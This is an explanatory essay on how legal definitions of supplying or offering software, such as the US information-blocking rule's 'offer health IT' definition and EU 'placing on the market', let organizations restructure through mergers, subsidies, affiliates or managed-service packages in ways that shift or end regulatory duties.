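# How definitions of offering software to others let organizations restructure away obligations

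## How a legal duty can depend on supplying software to someone else

Many laws regulate a technology by placing duties on whoever supplies it. A company that sells a medical device or licenses a hospital records system may have to test it, keep documents about it and answer to an authority when it fails. A company that builds the same thing and keeps it often has fewer duties, and sometimes none. A supply trigger is wording that makes a duty begin when someone sells, licenses or otherwise provides a technology to someone else. Drafters have used supply triggers for products as different as health records software and AI models. Because a supply trigger requires two parties, an organization can change its duties by changing its relationship with the other party, for example by buying its customer.

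Suppose a firm writes software that looks for cancer in chest scans and licenses it to 100 independent clinics. A law requires anyone who supplies diagnostic software to another person to test it first and to report serious errors to a regulator. The firm clearly has these duties when it licenses the software to the clinics. It then buys all 100 clinics. Later it also starts to manage clinics it does not own, and provides the software as part of that service. The code is the same at every stage, but whether the firm must still test it and report errors depends on the law's wording.

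### The five parts of a supply trigger

When drafters make a legal duty depend on supplying software, they have to settle who acts, what technology the law covers, what counts as supply, who must receive the technology, and what is excluded. The Department of Health and Human Services' *45 CFR Part 171* provides an unusually complete example. This US rule against "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, defines at length what it means to "offer" health IT. The European counterpart is "placing on the market", which means making a product available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission (2022) explains the phrase in its Blue Guide, a handbook to EU product law. The guide is not binding, but the authorities that enforce product rules rely on it heavily, according to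 *The New Blue* (2022), a note by the law firm Cooley.

| Part | Offering health IT (US) | Placing on the market (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any individual or entity | A manufacturer or importer acting commercially; a non-profit can qualify, an occasional hobbyist in principle does not |
| What technology | Health IT with at least one module certified under a federal program | Each individual product, once manufacture is complete |
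| What act | Selling, licensing, holding out for sale or license, or otherwise supplying | An offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another right, paid or free; a loan or a gift counts |
| Who receives | "Other" individuals or entities | A second legal or natural person |
| What falls outside | Some subsidies, staff logins, patient portals, consulting and certain management services | Among other things, products made for the maker's own use, unless the particular law covers them |

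A gap in any one part can end the duty. If the invented law covered only firms that "sell" software, the firm could license it instead. If it covered selling and licensing, the firm could keep the software on its own servers, take in scans and send back reports. The American drafters prevented most of these workarounds with the words "otherwise provide or supply". They also counted deployment "by or for" others, so it does not matter whose staff operate the system. The European wording requires a transfer of some right in the product, though not a physical handover. It is less obvious that a clinic receiving only a report has received such a right.

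The own-use exclusion, which frees an organization from a duty when it builds a technology only for itself, is the exclusion that matters most for restructuring. The US version is narrow. The rule covers anyone who "develops or offers" certified health IT, and ONC's *FAQ Topics*, guidance from the federal health IT office, gives a single exception, for a health care provider that develops the technology itself and does not offer it to others. A software firm with no patients cannot use that exception, but perhaps could if it began running clinics. The EU exclusion is open to any manufacturer, but its scope is uncertain. Cooley pointed out that one example in the 2022 guide suggests that a manufacturer places products on the market when it supplies them to its own employees, which appears to conflict with the own-use exclusion the guide retains.

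Under the US definition, an organization's status also depends on whether it has certified technology at the time of the conduct in question. ONC confirms that the rule does not cover conduct after the organization has stopped holding or offering any, so an organization can leave the category by changing what it does. Until then, how much of its business the rule covers depends on whether the definition is categorical, covering everything the organization does once one activity qualifies, or functional, covering only the qualifying activity.

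### Why lawmakers draw the line at supply

The case for treating supply to others differently starts with the fact that a buyer can know less about the software than the firm that made it. The firm's engineers can open the code and rerun their tests, but a clinic using the software sees only a result on a screen. The recitals to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new EU law on liability for defective products, mention a similar problem for people injured by a product, who can find it hard to gather evidence when the technology is complex.

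Scale is another reason. Say each clinic reads 10,000 scans a year, and a fault makes the software miss one cancer in every 1,000 scans. A clinic that wrote its own faulty program would miss 10 cancers a year. The firm's product would miss 1,000 across the 100 clinics, so it makes sense to require the firm to do the testing, since one test there protects everybody. The liability directive similarly lets a court find a product defective without examining its actual fault if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective.

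Sales also produce records, such as contracts, advertisements and customs declarations, that inspectors can use to find software, whereas software kept in-house produces none of these. The European Commission links the central role of "making available" in EU law to the duties of everyone in the supply chain to ensure traceability and help keep non-compliant products out of circulation.

Professional users also often have their own regulator. Under EU rules, an employer must make sure that work equipment is suitable and safe. The US information-blocking rule explicitly separates suppliers from professional users in a similar way. A health care provider that falls outside the developer category is still covered by the rule, but under a more lenient standard. A developer is at fault if it knew or should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with access to records, while a provider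 must have known both that the practice was likely to interfere and that it was unreasonable.

The argument for keeping the duty is that the harm is unchanged, since the faulty software still misses 1,000 cancers a year after the firm buys the clinics. The worry about ignorant buyers loses force because maker and user are now the same organization, though the patients know no more than before. The lack of sales records makes the duty harder to enforce but no less necessary, and the clinics' own regulator is a substitute only if it examines software.

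EU legislators have accepted this argument in some fields. The Commission lists machinery, measuring instruments, equipment for explosive atmospheres and civil explosives as areas where the law covers products made for own use. Some EU product laws also apply at "putting into service", which in general product law means the first use of a product for its intended purpose, including use by the maker's employees. The liability directive is broader still. It defines manufacturers to include anyone who develops or makes a product "for their own use", and it covers software whether the user installs it or accesses it through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. However, the directive creates a duty to pay compensation after an injury rather than a duty to test products beforehand.

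### Three restructurings, and who holds the duty afterwards

The simplest restructuring is to use the technology in-house. If the firm merges the 100 clinics into itself, the 101 legal persons become one, which both makes the software and runs the business that uses it. This is called vertical integration. The Commission's test for supply requires an agreement between at least two legal persons, so under that test no supply takes place.

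The firm may prefer to keep each clinic as a separate company, so that the debts of one do not reach the others. It then passes the software to affiliates, which are companies that it controls, that control it, or that have the same controlling owner. A license from the firm to its subsidiary is still an agreement between two legal persons, so under the Commission's general test the duty survives, and the firm keeps its limited liability but loses the own-use exclusion. A drafter can reverse that result by adding the word "unaffiliated". The US health rule defines a health information network partly by exchange among "more than two unaffiliated" individuals or entities, which leaves out exchange within a single corporate group. Its definition of offering health IT refers only to "other" entities, and does not settle whether a sister company is one.

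The firm can sell a turnkey package, a ready-to-run service with the technology included, to clinics it does not own. For one monthly fee, it provides reception staff, billing, scheduling and scan reading, and no clinic signs a software license. The US definition of offering excludes some arrangements of this type, where a manager runs the health IT as part of a comprehensive and mostly non-IT set of administrative services that the provider would otherwise perform itself. This exclusion would do little for the invented firm, even if its software were certified, because the firm also "develops" the software. It could help a manager who had bought the software from someone else.

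The duty to test and report may pass to the customer. A managed clinic, for example, is still legally the provider of care, and its regulator may hold it responsible for software that it did not choose and cannot inspect. The duty may instead pass to another company, as when the firm moves the software into a subsidiary that does all the licensing and has few assets of its own. Some laws specify in advance who else is responsible. Under the liability directive, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative are liable alongside it. If neither exists in the EU, the company that warehouses and ships the product is liable alongside the manufacturer. The directive also bars contracts that limit liability toward the injured person.

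If the firm merges with its clinics under a law with a plain own-use exclusion, nobody has the duty unless health regulators impose an equivalent one. This outcome is probably the hardest to detect, because the firm stops filing reports and doesn't have to explain why.

### Regulatory arbitrage and the choice to make or buy

Restructuring of this sort is usually called regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, set out a general theory of it in "Regulatory Arbitrage" (Texas Law Review, December 2010). In his abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), the parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, restructuring to reduce regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics of the deal". A firm that buys the clinics on paper, while the old owners go on running them and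 keep the profits and losses, fits that description well. The description fits less well if the firm takes over the hiring, the debts and the risk of failure, because that changes the economics a good deal.

The economics behind this goes back to Coase (1937), *The Nature of the Firm*, which set out to explain why anyone organizes production inside a firm when the market could coordinate it. Coase argued that using the market has costs, because someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and a long-term contract has to leave open details that the buyer cannot yet foresee. When those costs exceed the cost of directing the work internally, making something is cheaper than buying it. Coase also observed that governments often treat a market transaction differently from the same transaction inside a firm. A sales tax applies only to the market transaction, so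 it tends to make firms larger. Quotas and price controls have a similar effect when they exempt firms that produce for themselves. He did not believe that such measures had brought firms into existence.

A supply trigger works much like Coase's sales tax. Suppose licensing the software to all 100 clinics costs the firm $4 million a year in negotiation and support, and owning the clinics and doing the work in-house would cost $5.5 million. The firm would license, but if a duty to test and report adds $2 million to the cost of licensing, it buys the clinics instead. If the in-house cost were $3.5 million, the firm would buy the clinics even without the duty, and if it were $7 million, the firm would license even with the duty. If M is the cost of using the market, H the cost of working in-house and D the cost of the duty, the duty changes the firm's structure only when M < H < M + D.

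Testing costs about the same for one outside customer as for 100. If a single remaining licensee keeps the duty in force, the firm saves little by buying 99 of the clinics, and saves most of the $2 million only when it buys the last one. Firms may therefore tend to restructure around a supply trigger completely or not at all.

Other constraints also discourage firms from restructuring. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, considered why there is not more arbitrage. She added two constraints to Fleischer's list of legal, professional, ethical and political constraints and transaction costs. The first is public reaction, such as the pressure on Uber after the disputes over its drivers' employment status and the scandals of 2017. The second is the bundling of laws, which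 means that a company often cannot pick one law without taking others with it. Bundling is likely to be the larger obstacle for the diagnostic firm. A firm that buys clinics to avoid a software duty also takes on medical licensing, a clinical payroll and malpractice claims, all of which belong in H.

### Telling escape from ordinary business

A firm can have good reasons to buy its customers that are unrelated to the duty. It may want the scans to improve the software, or the profit from treating patients. On the figures above, a firm with in-house costs of $3.5 million and one with costs of $5.5 million end up with the same structure, but only the second restructured because of the law, so one cannot tell from an organization chart why a firm restructured.

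Frank Partnoy's article on the subject, summarized in Georgetown Law's *Volume 107*, recommends considering what the decision-makers intended and expected, including whether they reasonably believed that the transaction deserved favorable treatment. Board papers would be the best evidence of that, but outsiders seldom see them. Dates are easier to get, and a firm that planned its purchase before anyone proposed the law was not trying to escape it. If makers of scheduling software, which the invented law does not cover, are buying clinics at the same rate, the duty is probably not the cause. A step with no apparent use except under the definition, such as handing the last two outside customers to a separate company just before the law takes effect, would be stronger evidence of avoidance, as would a return to licensing soon after a repeal.

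Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, concluded that obtaining inconsistent classifications under different regimes is not necessarily a problem in itself. The motive for restructuring makes no difference to the clinics' patients, since the duty has lapsed either way, but it matters to the design of an anti-avoidance rule, which is wording meant to keep a duty in place when an organization changes its form but not its activity. If the rule applies only where escape was the main purpose, the regulator has to prove motive, and a purchase with an honest business reason still ends the testing. The regulator does not have to prove motive under a rule tied to the activity, such as a duty on anyone who develops diagnostic software for use on patients. However, that rule also covers a hospital physicist who writes a small program for one ward, and own-use exclusions exist in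 large part to spare such people the full duties of a manufacturer.

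## Electronic health records: hospitals that host software for other practices

An electronic health records system stores patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. A small medical practice may not be able to afford a good one, so some American hospitals let independent practices keep their patients' records on the hospital's system for free or at a discount. If the software includes a certified component, the US information-blocking rule treats the hospital as a developer, even if nobody on its staff has written any code. In 2023 several organizations, including a health system and a software company, asked the federal health IT office, ONC, to change this, but it refused.

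### What a hospital risks by becoming a developer

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned information blocking by health care providers, developers of certified health IT, and networks through which organizations exchange records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, interference includes materially discouraging access to records, even by omission, so an organization can break the ban without refusing a request outright. For example, a software company that withholds the documentation a clinic needs to get at its own records could be blocking information. Exceptions protect some conduct, such as honoring a patient's request not to share a record.

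The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can fine a developer that breaks the rule up to $1 million per violation. The rule holds providers to a more lenient standard of knowledge, and those that break it face lower payments from federal health programs instead of fines.

A hospital's IT staff might set up the records system in a way that stops outside specialists from opening scan reports, without considering the effect as a careful team would have. If the hospital is only a provider, it has probably not broken the rule, because nobody there knew the setup was unreasonable, but if it is also a developer, it could face the fine because it should have known.

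### What it means to offer health IT

The rule covers anyone who "develops or offers" certified health IT, but it did not define "offer" until January 2024, when ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1) added a long definition.

The definition of offering software begins with holding it out for sale or license, which means presenting it as something a customer could obtain, whether or not anyone accepts. ONC included the phrase partly to stop companies from avoiding the definition by advertising a certified product and then agreeing to supply only uncertified software. The advertising itself counts as an offer, so a company that does this is a developer regardless of what it delivers.

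Supplying the software in any other way also counts. The price doesn't matter, so a hospital that charges less than cost still makes an offer. It also doesn't matter who wrote the software, which is how a hospital that only passes on a vendor's product becomes a developer.

A hospital offers health IT only if the software it supplies includes a certified component, or module, so hospitals are free to share many small tools. ONC gave the example of a macro (a short script that automates a task) that works only with one vendor's certified module. A hospital that gives the macro to the vendor's other customers does not offer health IT, because the macro itself contains no certified module. The same is true of an algorithm that advises doctors on treatment, unless someone supplies it inside a certified product. These distinctions apply even when a doctor looking at the screen cannot tell where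 the certified product ends.

ONC first proposed to cover software supplied "for use by" others. Its advisory committee asked it to clarify that giving people access to public health registries would not count, and other commenters asked about the interfaces through which phone apps and other outside programs request records. ONC concluded that "for use by" could leave hospitals unsure whether allowing such a connection counted as offering software. The final text instead covers software supplied "for deployment by or for" others. Roughly, a party deploys software when it relies on that software to run its own operations. An independent practice that writes its notes and sends its bills on a hospital's system has deployed it, but an insurer whose program requests a record from the hospital has not.

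The words "or for" also cover cloud hosting, where the practice may not run any servers itself. ONC confirmed that cloud hosting counts as an offer whether the practice has its own copy of the software or shares one with the host and other customers. Without those words, a hospital might have argued that it alone deployed the system and that the practice only logged in.

The recipient must be some "other" individual or entity. A hospital's employees and contractors do not count when they use its system in their work, and neither do independent professionals when they use it to treat patients in the hospital, to bill for that care or to train. A surgeon with her own office can therefore chart an operation on the hospital's system without the hospital being treated as offering her software, but the hospital is offering it if she also uses the system to run her office.

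The definition also excludes consultants who choose, configure or even operate certified software for a client, as long as they do not supply it. Only the exclusion for managers who take over most of a practice's administration covers parties that supply the certified software.

### From "own use" to "not offered to others"

Some hospitals write their own records software and have it certified. Before HTI-1, the rule excluded a provider that developed health IT "for its own use". A strict reading of those words could have caused trouble for ordinary hospital work, since patients read their results on hospital portals and independent surgeons write notes on hospital computers. ONC had said in 2020 that some such access was compatible with own use, but the exclusion did not specify how much.

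HTI-1 changed the exclusion to cover a provider that develops health IT "that is not offered to others". How much outside access a hospital can give before it counts as a developer now depends on the definition of an offer, which is the same for every hospital. ONC wanted to treat hospitals that write their own software the same as hospitals that buy it. Either kind of hospital is a developer if it supplies the system to an independent practice, but not if it keeps the system for its own operations.

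An exclusion based on "not offered to others" seems better drafted than a bare own-use exclusion. It refers to a defined list of acts, which a hospital's lawyer can check, while "own use" describes a purpose, and a hospital can have several purposes at once. However, any gap in the list is also a gap in the exclusion.

### The dispute over extended records systems

More than thirty submissions on HTI-1 commented on the meaning of an offer, a developer, or both. More than a dozen expressed general support for the proposals, and none expressed general opposition. Commenters disagreed about hosting, and several wanted ONC to exclude providers that host a records system for other providers or "extend" their own. One software developer instead suggested excluding resale between providers on non-discriminatory terms.

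Some of these commenters argued that a hospital is already subject to the rule as a provider and should not face "more stringent" requirements for helping a neighbor. ONC replied that anyone who supplies health IT, subsidized or not, has opportunities to interfere with the recipient's records, for example by withholding documentation. The developer that wanted an exclusion for resale conceded that a hospital reselling its software could configure it in ways that might amount to information blocking, but said it had not seen this among the providers reselling its product.

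That testimony deserves some weight, but a vendor is poorly placed to notice a subtle setting in a system that someone else runs, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its resellers happy. ONC based its own case more on hospitals' opportunity to misbehave than on examples of them doing so. Hospitals do have that opportunity, because the practice depends on the hospital for its records, as a customer depends on a software company, and may also compete with the hospital for patients.

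Commenters also argued that the company that wrote the software should be responsible for its design flaws. ONC largely agreed, pointing to a provision in the statute that makes each individual or entity liable only for its own acts. The vendor therefore remains liable if a flaw in its code amounts to information blocking, even when a hospital hosts the software. The hospital is liable for its own acts, such as writing a contract that stops the practice from taking its records elsewhere.

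Commenters' most practical objection was that small practices could not afford software that exchanges records well if they had to get it from another source. ONC's rule partly answers this with the subsidy exclusion, under which paying for someone's software does not count as offering it. In ONC's example, a health system arranges with a software developer to pay 85% of the cost of any contract for the developer's records system. The health system gives a code to independent clinics that serve poorer patients, and a clinic that gives the developer the code gets the discount. The developer hosts the software. On a bill of $40,000 a year, the health system would pay $34,000 and the clinic $6,000, and the health system would not count as a developer.

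If the same health system hosts and supports certified software for the same clinic, it is offering that software, even if the clinic pays less than $6,000. ONC distinguishes between supplying money and supplying the software. When the health system only subsidizes the software, the clinic has its own contract with a company that is already a developer, so the stricter standard still applies to whoever runs the software.

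The subsidy exclusion applies only if the donor does not limit how the recipient uses the software to access or exchange records for any lawful purpose. ONC counts limits imposed through spoken statements and patterns of conduct as well as contract terms, regardless of the donor's motive. Two large clinical societies worried that donors would use subsidies to attract referrals for medical imaging. ONC declined to add a test for referrals, noting that other laws, including the federal ban on kickbacks, may apply. A donor can tie its money to one vendor's product and keep the exclusion as long as the product and the terms leave the recipient free to share records.

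A hospital thus has an approved way to stop being a developer. It can move its hosted practices onto their own contracts with the vendor and pay most of the bill. As the text is written, its IT staff could keep configuring and operating the software as consultants, since the vendor would be supplying it. This wouldn't work everywhere, because a vendor may not want hundreds of two-doctor customers, and the hospital may value having everyone's records on one system. Where it does work, the practices lose little protection.

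ONC had not proposed a general exemption for hospitals that host software for other practices, and some providers and developers supported keeping those hospitals within the definition. ONC deferred any further exclusions for future consideration.

### One hosted practice, and everything else the hospital does

The rule defines a health information network by the functions an organization performs, but developer status applies to the organization as a whole. ONC confirmed that this status covers even conduct that involves no certified software.

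The two definitions differ greatly for a hospital that treats 50,000 patients a year and hosts records for a single two-doctor practice. Under the categorical definition, the hospital is a developer when it handles a request about any of its own patients, whereas under a functional definition it would be a developer only in running the system for the two doctors. As with the diagnostic firm's last licensee, a hospital that hosts 20 practices and moves 19 of them to the vendor does not change its status under the categorical definition.

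One commercial software developer told ONC that it should be able to run a consulting entity that does only work excluded from the definition of an offer, without that work bringing the developer under the rule. It pointed out that the rule does not cover rival consultants with no certified software. ONC answered that this would require changing the structure of the developer definition, which was outside the scope of the rulemaking. It added that being covered might attract business, as some customers may prefer a consultant whom the government can penalize for blocking information. That seems optimistic, because customers would have to know which consultants the rule covers, and ONC acknowledged that they may need to investigate. ONC's public list of certified products does not name companies that only resell them, and a developer may sell consulting under a different name.

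The exchange leaves it unclear whether a separately incorporated affiliate shares a developer's status. The developer asked about a "consulting entity", which could mean a division of the same company or a separate company. ONC's answer follows directly from the categorical definition if the entity is a division. If it is a separate company, the text suggests that it does not share the developer's status. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the definition to "an individual or entity" and has no clause that extends it to affiliates, although the drafters did consider affiliation when they defined a network. The statute also limits each entity's liability to its own acts. And when ONC described who falls outside the rule, it referred to any entity that does only excluded work and does not otherwise meet the definition, without requiring the same of its parent.

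A separately incorporated affiliate therefore probably does not share the status unless it develops or offers certified software itself, although HHS could argue in a particular case that the two companies act as one.

A hospital could also use this reading by creating a subsidiary that gets the records system from the vendor and supplies it to both the hospital and the independent practices. The subsidiary would be a developer and the hospital its customer, so the hospital's own conduct toward its 50,000 patients would return to the standard for providers. The order of supply matters because if the hospital held the license and passed it to the subsidiary, the hospital would be licensing software to another entity, which is an offer.

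If a hospital buys a practice and merges it into itself, there is no other entity to supply. If it keeps the practice as a separate company, the practice could still count as an "other" entity. ONC described the conduct it meant to cover as supplying software to other entities for use in "their own independent operations". This suggests that a practice the hospital both owns and runs might not count, but the phrase is in the agency's explanation and not in the regulation.

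| Arrangement between hospital and practice | Is the hospital a developer? | Who answers for running the practice's system |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays 85% of the practice's bill and the vendor hosts | No, if the subsidy does not restrict sharing of records | The vendor, as a developer |
| Hospital hosts the system, at any price | Yes, for everything it does | The hospital, as a developer |
| Hospital's subsidiary gets the system from the vendor and supplies both | Probably not | The subsidiary, as a developer |
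| Hospital buys the practice and merges it into itself | No | The hospital, as a provider |
| Hospital buys the practice and keeps it as a separate company | Unclear | The hospital, as a developer or as a provider |

The table applies to a hospital that supplies certified software to nobody else. Of these arrangements, only the merger clearly replaces a developer's duties with a provider's. It is also the most expensive, and few hospitals would buy a practice just to change which duties apply to them.

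### Leaving certification, and the documents that came with it

The rule's definition of a developer depends on certification, which is voluntary, so a company that has never certified anything can sell records software to every clinic in the country without being a developer under the rule. A vendor of complete systems that gave up certification would lose much of its market, because hospitals rely on certified records systems to take part in Medicare's programs for exchanging records. A company that sells a scheduling tool or an add-on algorithm may have no customers who need certification, but offering even one certified module would bring all its other software within the rule. Providers and networks cannot avoid the rule by forgoing certification, because their definitions do not depend on it.

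Certification has also carried a duty specific to AI. HTI-1 required certified records software to give users 31 items of information about the predictive models supplied with it, such as an alert that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these models and publish a summary of how they did so.

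This duty had its own supply trigger. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), it applied when a model was "supplied as part of certified health IT". If a hospital built its own sepsis model and added it to the records system, nobody had supplied the model in that sense. A separate company that sold the same model directly to hospitals also seems to have been outside the duty, even if the alert appeared on the same screen. The duty therefore depended on how the hospital got the model, although the risk to the patient was the same in each case.

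In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the documentation requirement in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The package is now final, and the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the documents during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some opponents argued that the documents' real readers were the hospital teams that choose and oversee software.

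ONC's point about clinicians does not answer that objection, because a purchasing committee can use a document even if no doctor opens it. The essay also notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. From the end of December, a hospital that wants the information will have to require it in its contract with the vendor. An independent practice on a hosted system may have no contract with the vendor, and would have to rely on the hospital to request it.

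### HTI-5 and enforcement

HTI-5 does not change who counts as a developer. The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), amends Parts 170 and 172 of the health regulations, while the definitions of an offer and a developer are in Part 171. ONC had also proposed changes to the information-blocking rules, mostly to the exceptions, but postponed them. AHIMA's *HTI-5 Summary FAQ* called these changes minor. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of records software, welcomed the delay and said ONC had taken its objections seriously.

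The package may still indirectly change who counts as a developer. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria ONC uses to certify software. The final version removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). A company whose only certified module met a removed criterion may fall outside the developer definition without restructuring. Certification should also become easier to get, which could bring other companies under the definition.

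HHS announced a crackdown on information blocking in September 2025, and federal regulators were handling thousands of claims by October 2026, according to *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026). A claim is an allegation, so the total is weak evidence of how many organizations have paid a penalty, and even weaker evidence that hospitals that host software have become targets of enforcement.

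According to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*, developers could lose their certification if found to be information blocking. For a vendor of complete records systems, that could be worse than a fine. It matters less to a hospital that hosts another company's product, since the hospital has no certification to lose. A company that loses certification and has no other certified software could also stop counting as a developer, though only for its later conduct.

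There is little evidence that hospitals or vendors have restructured to avoid developer status. In comments on HTI-1, organizations asked for a different definition, which is much easier than reorganizing around the existing one. It would also be hard to tell from outside whether a hospital had moved its practices onto subsidized vendor contracts to avoid developer status or just to save its IT department the work.

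## Turnkey packages: when software comes as part of a managed service

Many American medical practices pay a company to run their business side. The company leases the office, orders supplies, handles payroll and negotiates with insurers, and it often also provides the electronic records system. If software is a small enough part of what the company sells, it can supply certified software to an independent practice without counting as a developer under the information-blocking rule, although a hospital that hosts the same software for the practice does count as one.

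Companies like this existed long before the rule. Many states restrict who may own a medical practice, usually to licensed clinicians, and investors who cannot own the practice often own the company that manages it.

### Why ONC excluded management companies

The exclusion is subparagraph (3)(iii) of the definition of offering health IT. Under § 171.102 of the Code of Federal Regulations, supplying certified software for others to deploy counts as an offer "under any arrangement except" one that fits this subparagraph. The definition's main sentence singles out no other exclusion. Unlike a donor that supplies only money or a consultant that supplies only advice or labor, a management company often supplies the software itself. ONC (2023) pointed this out when it proposed the exclusion, so it knew it was exempting a real supply of software.

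ONC worried that the rule might lead management companies to take the records system out of their packages to avoid being treated as developers, leaving practices to deal with software vendors themselves. A large practice could hire someone for that, but in a small one the job might fall to a doctor. The exclusion removes this reason for splitting up the package.

It also gives software resellers a reason to call themselves management companies. ONC expected some resellers to do this and argued that requiring them to bundle the software with other services would reduce the risk of "simple, pretextual rebranding".

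### The four conditions

In its explanation of the final rule, ONC set out four conditions, and a package has to meet all of them:

1. The company acts on the practice's behalf in dealings with the developers or vendors that the software comes from.
2. One company provides the whole package under one contract, and the package covers a comprehensive range of administrative or operational work that the practice would otherwise do itself.
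3. The package includes several items or services that are not health IT.
4. Non-IT services account for more than half of the hours the company puts into the package each year, and also for more than half of what the practice pays the company each year.

ONC's examples of non-IT services include credentialing (proving a doctor's qualifications to insurers and hospitals), buying medical supplies, managing staff and looking after the premises. The yearly cost includes anything the company buys and then bills to the practice, such as the software license.

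ONC also concluded that the company cannot be the developer of any health IT in the package, because the company is supposed to represent the practice in dealings with the developer. This rule covers "any" health IT, not only certified products. So a management company would seem to lose the exclusion if it wrote its own program for collecting patients' medical histories and added it to a package built around another firm's certified records system.

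The more-than-half test appears only in ONC's explanation. The regulation requires a "comprehensive array of predominantly non-health IT" functions but doesn't specify how to measure "predominantly". A company also appears to qualify under the regulation if it only runs the software from day to day and doesn't deal with vendors. A cautious company would follow the explanation, but a court would start from the regulation and might decide, for example, to measure by cost alone.

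### A contract that passes on cost and fails on hours

Suppose a management company charges a six-doctor practice $600,000 a year for the following package.

| Item | Company's hours per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| License for certified records software | 0 | $80,000 |
| Running the software, training and help desk | 3,300 | $165,000 |
| Rent and utilities | 100 | $180,000 |
| Medical supplies and equipment | 500 | $95,000 |
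| Hiring and payroll | 1,200 | $48,000 |
| Credentialing and insurer contracts | 800 | $32,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | $600,000 |

The four non-IT items cost $355,000, or 59% of the total, so the package passes the cost test. But they take only 2,600 of the 5,900 hours, or 44%, so it fails the hours test, and the company is offering health IT. Developer status applies to the whole company, so the company is also a developer in its dealings with every other practice it manages, even if all its other contracts pass both tests.

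Paying more of the practice's bills would not help the company. Another $100,000 of rent would raise the non-IT share of the cost to 65% but leave the hours unchanged. Having two tests makes sense because a reseller could easily pass a cost test by routing its clients' rent through its own accounts.

Several other changes would work:

- **Adding a receptionist.** If the company supplies a receptionist for 1,800 hours and $45,000 a year, non-IT services make up 57% of the hours and 62% of the cost.
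- **Moving the help desk to the software vendor.** Suppose the vendor takes over 1,000 hours of support for the same $50,000 that the company used to charge. The vendor's staff then appear in the package only as a cost, and non-IT services make up 53% of the company's own hours. The cost shares don't change.
- **Having the practice sign the license.** The company would no longer supply the software, and could go on running it under the exclusion for consultants, which has no more-than-half test.

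Moving the help desk into a second contract between the company and the practice probably would not work. That contract would be entirely for IT services, and the exclusion for consultants does not cover software the consultant supplies.

A package that passes one year can fail the next. With the receptionist, the company spends 4,400 hours on non-IT work and 3,300 on IT. If replacing the records system the next year adds 1,500 hours of installation and training, IT work rises to 4,800 hours and the package fails. The company might not know this until December, although the rule looks at its status at the time of the conduct in question. The package would also fail if the company replaced the receptionist with online booking. As management companies automate clerical work, they may find the hours test harder to pass, even if they handle patients' records as before.

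Hours and costs are a rough guide to whether a company is mainly a manager or a software supplier, but they don't measure its power over patients' records, which the rule is meant to address. A company that spends 45% of its hours on IT can obstruct a request for records as easily as one that spends 55%.

### The practice answers for its manager

When a package meets the conditions, ONC treats the practice as accountable for any information blocking the company commits on its behalf, because the exclusion depends on seeing the company as an extension of the practice. ONC suggested that practices might ask the company to promise in the contract not to block information without their direction, knowledge or approval.

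When the duty moves to the practice, the practice is held to the more lenient standard for providers, which requires actual knowledge. The possible penalty is lower payments from federal health programs instead of a fine, so a practice that takes no money from those programs may face no penalty.

Suppose the company manages three practices in one town and sets up their records system so that sending a file to a rival practice takes two weeks. The company knows this is unreasonable, but the doctors haven't noticed. If the company were a developer, it could face the fine. Under the exclusion, only the practices are accountable, and ONC's explanation does not settle whether the company's knowledge counts as theirs. Courts often treat a client as knowing what its agent knows about the agent's work. If they did so here, the doctors would be penalized for a setting they had never seen. Otherwise,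 probably nobody would be penalized.

A contractual promise would let the practice sue the company afterwards, but it would not give patients or rival doctors a claim. Its value also depends on the practice's bargaining power. ONC describes an agent that acts for its client, but a management company that controls the office lease, payroll and insurer contracts may have more power than the doctors it works for.

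The software vendor remains a developer throughout and is responsible for its own conduct. Moving the help desk to the vendor and adding a receptionist both free the management company from developer status. Moving the help desk may be better for patients, though, because the vendor's support staff work under the stricter standard.

### Warnings about consulting arms

Only four commenters discussed this exclusion in 2023, and none opposed it. Some commenters warned that organizations in health care and elsewhere might set up consulting operations to supply software outside the rule. They thought this could create conflicts of interest and put companies still under the rule at a disadvantage. One commenter asked for sufficient protections but did not suggest any further conditions.

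ONC replied that a company could not qualify for the exclusion by renaming a resale business or by adding a few non-IT services to a package that was mostly software. It considered the exclusion well enough designed for "the market today", but acknowledged that market changes could make abuse more likely, in which case it might amend the definition. The reply is convincing about crude relabeling, but less so about a company like the one above, which provides real management services and would only have to add one more receptionist to qualify.

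Another commenter wanted ONC to exclude the reselling and hosting of one vendor's software. ONC refused, but pointed out that a health care provider can also use the management exclusion. A hospital that hosts records for a small practice could also take over the practice's payroll, purchasing and credentialing, and stop counting as a developer, as long as it had not written the software and did not supply software to anyone else outside the exclusion. The hospital would then face a more lenient standard, even though the practice would depend on it more than before.

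A software developer cannot use the exclusion just by opening a management division. In ONC's *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023* (2023), the transcript of a May 2023 meeting, the official Rachel Nelson described the developer definition as "in for a penny, in for a pound". A company that licenses certified software in one line of business is therefore still a developer when it manages practices in another.

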